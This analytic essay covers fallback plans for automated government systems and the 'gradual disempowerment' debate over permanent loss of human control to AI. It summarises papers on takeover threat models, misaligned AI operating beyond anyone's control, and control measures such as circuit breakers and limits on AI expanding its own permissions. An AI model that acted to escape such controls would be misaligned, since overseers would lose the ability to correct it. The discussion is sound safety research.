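The deadline passed on 3 April 2026, and some agencies stopped using some systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes their answers and published records. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, and reported on its compliance for 90 others, including tools that help review colonoscopy results. The State Department's records showed that it had retired one use that had been in a pilot earlier in the year.

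Other agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records-management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools. Five departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, had posted no update.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the government's inventory for 2025, and another 110 in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Many of these exemptions may be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But each agency judges its own systems, and saves itself work by deciding that the rules don't apply.

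The retirements show that agencies can drop recent or experimental uses when a deadline forces them to choose. They don't show that people took over any of the work, and FedScoop doesn't name any long-established system that an agency had to switch off.

| Rule | Covers | Position in late 2026 | What it keeps possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | In force, with changes under negotiation | A human decision in individual cases |
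| DORA | Technology suppliers to financial firms | In force | Leaving a supplier |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Overriding or stopping a system |
| OMB instruction | High-impact AI in US federal agencies, except national security systems | Deadline passed in April 2026 | Ending a use that fails minimum practices |

### An exit plan for a benefits agency

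Suppose a court orders the benefits agency to stop using its program. The agency still receives 2,000 cases each working day. Fifty of its staff have stayed in practice through parallel running, and 25 of them can leave their usual jobs immediately. The other 25 join after 10 working days, once colleagues can cover for them, and 25 new recruits finish training after 20 working days. For simplicity, each person decides 20 cases a day.

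| Working days | Clerks | Cases decided each day | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 25 | 500 | 15,000 |
| 11–20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 21–30 | 75 | 1,500 | 30,000 |

After 30 working days, 30,000 cases are waiting, compared with 45,000 without the reinforcements. A hundred clerks would only keep the backlog steady, and clearing it within another 60 working days would take 125. Recovery therefore needs more people than normal manual operation does, and the agency has to budget for them.

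People who already receive a benefit should keep getting their last payment, so that nobody loses an income because the program stopped. The agency then sorts each day's 2,000 cases by how much harm a delay would do, using a few questions on the form:

1. 200 new claims from people with no money for food or rent.
2. 500 other new claims.
3. 500 changes likely to raise an award, such as a lost job.
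4. 800 changes likely to lower an award or leave it the same.

In the first ten days, the clerks decide all the urgent claims and 300 of the other new ones each day. By day 20 they have caught up with new claims. On day 30 the backlog consists of 6,000 people waiting for an increase and 24,000 cases from the last group.

Leaving the last group until the end costs money. If half of those 24,000 awards should have fallen by $20 a week, and the average wait is three weeks, the agency overpays by $720,000. The agency would be wise to write most of that off, since recalculating thousands of small debts would occupy the clerks it needs for the backlog.

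The clerks should also record their awards in the format the program used. The rent and school meals offices can then keep using their own software, just as universities could process teachers' grades in 2020.

### When stopping does more harm

Even a good exit plan may be worse than the system it replaces. If the program gets 10% of cases wrong and clerks get 4% wrong, stopping the program for 30 days would prevent 3,600 wrong decisions among the 60,000 cases that arrive, but leave 30,000 cases waiting. That is about eight delays for each mistake avoided, which may be worthwhile because the delayed cases are the least urgent and a family can lose its home after a wrong refusal. If the program gets only 5% wrong, there are 50 delays for each mistake avoided, and the agency should probably keep the program running while engineers repair it.

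In some work, the fallback is too dangerous to practice live. No regulator would switch off collision avoidance in crowded airspace as a drill, so controllers and pilots should practice working without it in simulators.

Expense is a serious objection to keeping people idle. A hundred spare clerks would cost $12 million a year at $60 an hour. The 50 part-time clerks in the example cost a twentieth of that, but the agency would face a large backlog if it ever needed them. A welfare agency can choose a level between the two. A private insurer caught in the competitive trap has less freedom, and may keep a fallback only if a rule requires every insurer to do so.

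The hardest objection to answer is that organisations will write withdrawal plans and never rehearse them. DORA requires plans to be "sufficiently tested", which a firm could interpret as very little testing. OMB asks for a plan but not a drill, and the AI Act requires a stop button but no such plan. Regulators could ask agencies to publish how many cases their staff decided in the last drill and how many they got wrong. If a drill shows that 25 clerks can decide 300 cases a day instead of the 500 the plan assumed, the agency will know that the backlog after ten days would be 17,000 cases instead of 15,000, and it can train more people before a court order arrives.

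## Whether local dependence adds up to a permanent loss of human control

A benefits agency relies on other organisations when it stops using an automated program. A court orders the change, other offices lend staff, and colleges train recruits. If all of them had also handed most of their work to automated systems, nobody might be able to order the change or carry it out. Some researchers fear that a whole society could reach this position through many ordinary decisions to delegate.

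Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They also presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue from history, economics and reasoning about incentives, and report no new experiments.

### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs as follows:

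1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they need human work and thought.
2. AI can remove that need.
3. Firms and governments that refuse to delegate lose ground to those that don't.
4. Once the need has gone, these systems drift away from what people want. Where harming people already pays, AI may do it more effectively.
5. Lost influence in one domain makes it harder to resist losses in the others.
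6. People could therefore lose the power to steer any of them, and be unable to get it back.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Firms mostly pay people to make things that other people want. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people need.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-dependent government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Human police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, so automating them would remove another check on the government.

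Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could pass to each other would not have that limit.

People might lose control and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

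### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could permanently lose control even if no AI seeks power and every system does exactly what its owner asks. Suppose firms replace most of their workers with AI, and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people can no longer strike, because employers don't need them, and the government relies on taxes from AI companies instead of theirs. When voters ask for limits on AI, ministers worry about losing revenue, and they use AI systems to draft the law and estimate its cost.

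An income paid by the state solves an economic problem by making people depend more on the state, while the state comes to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, argues that economists may expect governments to fix the problem, while political scientists may look to culture or the economy. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but governments, culture and the economy are all coming to rely less on people at the same time.

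The claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible" follows from this. The systems in England, Australia, the Netherlands and Chicago ended partly because of outside pressure from students, courts and an expiring grant. If the society-wide argument is right, people would eventually have no outside body with enough leverage to help them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, researcher Tom Davidson accepts the paper's point about culture but doubts that people could permanently lose control if AI is well-behaved. He argues that people could ask their own AI systems to invest for them, warn them of danger and help them coordinate. He finds the paper's argument convincing only if AI systems are misaligned, with aims that conflict with people's, or if a few people seize power.

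His objection is strongest for people who own a lot. Even they may not be safe for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people own much less. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone living on a state income has nothing else if the government cuts it. Good AI advice would help that person see the cut coming but would not give them a way to stop it.

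### Evidence and forecasts

History partly supports the first premise. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers often extended schooling and political rights. But institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s and has remained one, though it still needs its workers and taxpayers. The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different doubt, that if institutions already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, the means of correcting them may be weaker than the argument assumes.

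The claim that AI can remove the need for people is a forecast. According to The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no overall effect on employment so far, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed jobs, such as writing. Healthy employment figures are at most weak evidence against the forecast. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before full automation. A labour market on that path would at first look much like one that never collapsed.

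The evidence for the premise about competition is mixed. The competitive trap is real in theory, but AI companies paused some work in 2026 without a binding agreement that their rivals would do the same. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist will "eventually be displaced" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible where one side can take all of the other's business or win a war.

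Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of how influence passes between the economy, culture and the state. For decades, the industry used its profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. But the same links later helped people resist it. Doctors changed public opinion, governments raised taxes and banned advertising, and smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12%.

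Nobody has direct evidence that local dependence adds up to a permanent loss of human control, because no society has lost control in this way. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, though they also think people can still intervene. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed their paper but also knew of no good solution.

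### From costly exits to no exit

A society can depend on a thousand automated systems that are each expensive to remove and still be able to change course. If returning the work to people costs £30m per system, the total is £30bn. Removing 50 systems a year would spread that over 20 years, at £1.5bn a year, which a large country could afford. Governments removed leaded petrol in a similar way, one country after another.

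The number of organisations that could each stop using AI overstates how many could stop at once if they rely on the same fallback. Suppose 100 agencies each plan to borrow 50 people from a national pool of 500 trained clerks. Any ten agencies could stop using AI together, and a drill at any single agency would succeed. But if all 100 use the same AI model and a fault stops it, they will need 5,000 clerks. The government would then be under great pressure to restore the model, even if it had planned to stop using it.

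A shared failure of this kind causes a crisis, but not necessarily a permanent loss of control. The government could spend the next ten years training clerks. The loss becomes permanent only if dependencies also weaken people's ability or willingness to recover. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes one such chain, taken from a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate more because they are less efficient than AI, their abilities fade, and resistance becomes steadily harder.

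How far such a chain goes depends on how strongly each loss leads to the next. As a simple illustration, suppose people have 100 points of influence over society and lose 10 of them. Each point lost then causes a further loss of *k* points elsewhere. If *k* is less than 1, the total loss is

10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − *k*).

| Further loss per point lost (*k*) | Total loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
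| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

Losses that reinforce one another can therefore stop well short of disaster. Resistance also reduces the total loss. If each lost point would lead to the loss of another 0.9 points, but protests and new laws win back 0.3 of those points, *k* falls to 0.6 and the total loss is 25 points instead of 100. The formula leaves out slow recovery, which could reduce the loss further.

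Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is in effect about the size of *k*, which nobody has measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and whether democratic votes still change outcomes. Researchers would also need to learn how a change in one affects the others.

### AI as a normal technology

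The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people and institutions to stay in charge. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They stress that institutions shape how people use a technology, and reject the idea that a technology determines its own effects on society.

In slides on the same work, Narayanan describes four stages that a new capability has to pass through before it changes much: the invention of a method, such as a language model; the development of products built on it, such as an AI code editor; early adoption; and adaptation by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly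 where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers will demand evidence that it is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control a system without being smarter than it. Engineers can audit and monitor it, build circuit breakers that stop it when it goes outside set limits, and give it only the access its task requires. On this view, controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that their thesis doesn't depend on new models being disappointing, so a more capable model is not enough to refute it.

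The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed, and that controls are not enough unless developers align the AI, which means making its aims match what people want.

But gradual disempowerment doesn't need AI to spread quickly. British post offices came to depend on Horizon over many years, during which the institutions around it could have acted. Slow adoption gives people time to notice a problem and keep a fallback, but it can also make each step look too small to oppose. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends less on how slowly AI spreads than on whether institutions use the time well.

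In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer it to precautionary restrictions on what AI companies may release, partly because powers to impose such restrictions tend to expand. Most of their examples concern misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, but a working fallback for an automated system is also a form of resilience. They admit that resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate, and that the American government is bad at this. If they are right, ordinary institutions could keep control but may not do what that requires.

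Even if people do spend more time controlling AI, as predicted, the number of jobs in AI control would not show who makes the decisions. A reviewer who signs 400 files but can check only 40 has such a job, but little real authority.

### Resistance and conflict

Another criticism is that people in the gradual scenarios resist too little. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines two of these scenarios, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that AI could disempower people gradually but thinks a smooth decline is unlikely. He objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that might slow or reverse it.

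He describes several ways in which a society could change course:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of AI could likewise lead to restrictions before the feared event occurs.
- **Organised conflict.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters won rules on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Groups that profit from AI would organise as well.
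- **Different institutions.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in different ways, so it may spread at different speeds.
- **Personal reactions.** Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent systems that limit their freedom.

Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens before advanced AI arrives, because people expect the technology. This break could speed up, slow or stop AI development. Forecasting disempowerment might even prevent it by alarming enough people.

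He is right that the scenario needs a better account of opposition. The British monarchy lost its power through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed after losing a civil war and James II later lost his throne. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the monarch long ago lost real authority over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of control that leaves the old forms in place, but in their scenario it happens quietly.

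However, Jedlička goes too far in claiming that Kulveit and colleagues consider only harmful feedback. They discuss the hope that states, markets and culture will keep one another in check, and argue that attempts to use one to restrain another can backfire. They also propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI autonomy and stronger democratic processes. But they don't explain who would fight for these measures or how those people might win, and Jedlička's criticism is most useful on this point.

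Resistance also has to succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, which would make later revolts even harder. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval. He does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

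Differences between countries may be the best reason to doubt that humans would lose control worldwide and permanently. Suppose the world has ten blocs, and each has an 80% chance of losing control. The chance that all ten lose it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if their outcomes are independent, but 80% if they all share the same outcome. The difference matters because a bloc that kept its skills and institutions could help others recover theirs.

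Competition between states could spread a loss of human control from one to another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that give up the gains from AI may end up weaker than those whose people have lost the most influence. A country that held back would then need allies, or some advantage that AI could not give its rivals.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts over-reliance and loss of control in different categories. According to the research institute IISD, the report lists a possible loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, along with effects on jobs.

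ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. According to the report, some experts find this implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously. It becomes more likely if systems are misaligned. Current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant ways.

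The findings on reliance are more modest and better supported. According to Computer Weekly's summary, relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias. These effects on individuals make one step in the society-wide argument more plausible, because people who think less critically about AI may also oversee it less well. They don't establish that a society would be unable to recover. The report's first edition, in January 2025, did describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them, but it presented this as a scenario.

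### A framework for irreversible decisions

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose a way to keep delegation from becoming permanent. They think that trying to prove an advanced system will always be right is hopeless, and that society should instead make sure no single system can cause harm that people cannot undo.

They start by measuring how much each person, institution or AI system decides. They multiply the number of decisions it makes in a given time by the average impact of a decision and by the number of places where each decision takes effect. They then multiply this total by the share of decisions that take effect without "substantive external reversal". If a program makes 2,000 awards a day worth $200 each, and three departments act on every award, the total is 1.2 million. If people properly review only 10% of the awards, the adjusted total is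 about 1.08 million. Having people sign every file without properly reviewing more of them would not reduce the adjusted total.

Whoever has the highest second figure is, in their terms, the system's effective centre of control. To keep that centre human, they set three boundaries:

1. AI has no authority to take decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using lethal force.
2. AI has no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, power grids or large computing clusters.
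3. AI can expand its own abilities or permissions only very slowly unless outsiders approve.

Shu and Wei also show that even a very low error rate can make an irreversible loss likely if a system acts often enough. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that the three boundaries will always keep people in control, but the proof has gaps. Even if the boundaries limit how fast an AI system's powers grow, small yearly increases could add up to a large one unless reviewers also cap the total. The proof also assumes that an upper limit on AI's control would be lower than the control people have, but it could be higher. Their measure also needs a common unit for impact, and it is hard to see how to put benefit awards and missile launches on the same scale.

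A more serious gap is that an organisation's dependence on a system can become irreversible even if each of the system's decisions can be reversed. A benefits agency can correct any award its program makes, so the first boundary wouldn't stop the agency from losing its clerks over fifteen years. Shu and Wei themselves describe how staff cuts and neglected exception procedures make an early choice steadily harder to reverse. Their boundaries would work better if they also required an organisation to treat the loss of its last working fallback as an irreversible decision and get outside approval for it.

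They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested or calibrated the framework in real organisations. For now, its practical value is as a list of powers to withhold and a demand that human control be real "in substance rather than in ceremony".

### Delegation that people may want to keep

Perhaps some delegation should last, such as the rule that pilots follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. If a program wrongly refused 1% of valid claims and clerks wrongly refused 5%, returning the work to clerks would hurt claimants, so a society might have no reason to keep that option.

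The ability to return a decision to people can still be worth paying for when nobody expects to use it. In the earlier example, parallel running kept 50 clerks in practice for $600,000 a year. Suppose those clerks would save claimants $50m in a year when the program failed badly. Keeping them in practice is then worth the expense if the chance of such a failure is above 1.2% a year ($600,000 ÷ $50m). An agency could accept that its program is better than its clerks and still want to keep them in practice. If the chance were only 0.1%, the money would do more good elsewhere.

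This calculation treats control purely as insurance. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. By the same reasoning, people who could not change how an automated system treated them would lack something important even if it treated them well. Kulveit and colleagues similarly count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall.

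Making an automated system easy to switch off can also be dangerous. People sometimes limit their own power on purpose, as when a constitution stops a temporary majority from abolishing elections. If a minister could switch off a fair automated benefits program at will, he could do so to punish his opponents. Claimants would be better protected if a court or parliament could end the program by an open procedure, with trained staff ready to take over, than if the program were permanent or the minister could end it alone.

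The case for keeping choices reversible is strongest when they bind people who had no say in them. Adults who are happy with an automated system can choose for themselves to rely on it. But if they let the last alternative disappear, they also make that choice for their children, who may want something different or discover a fault in the system.
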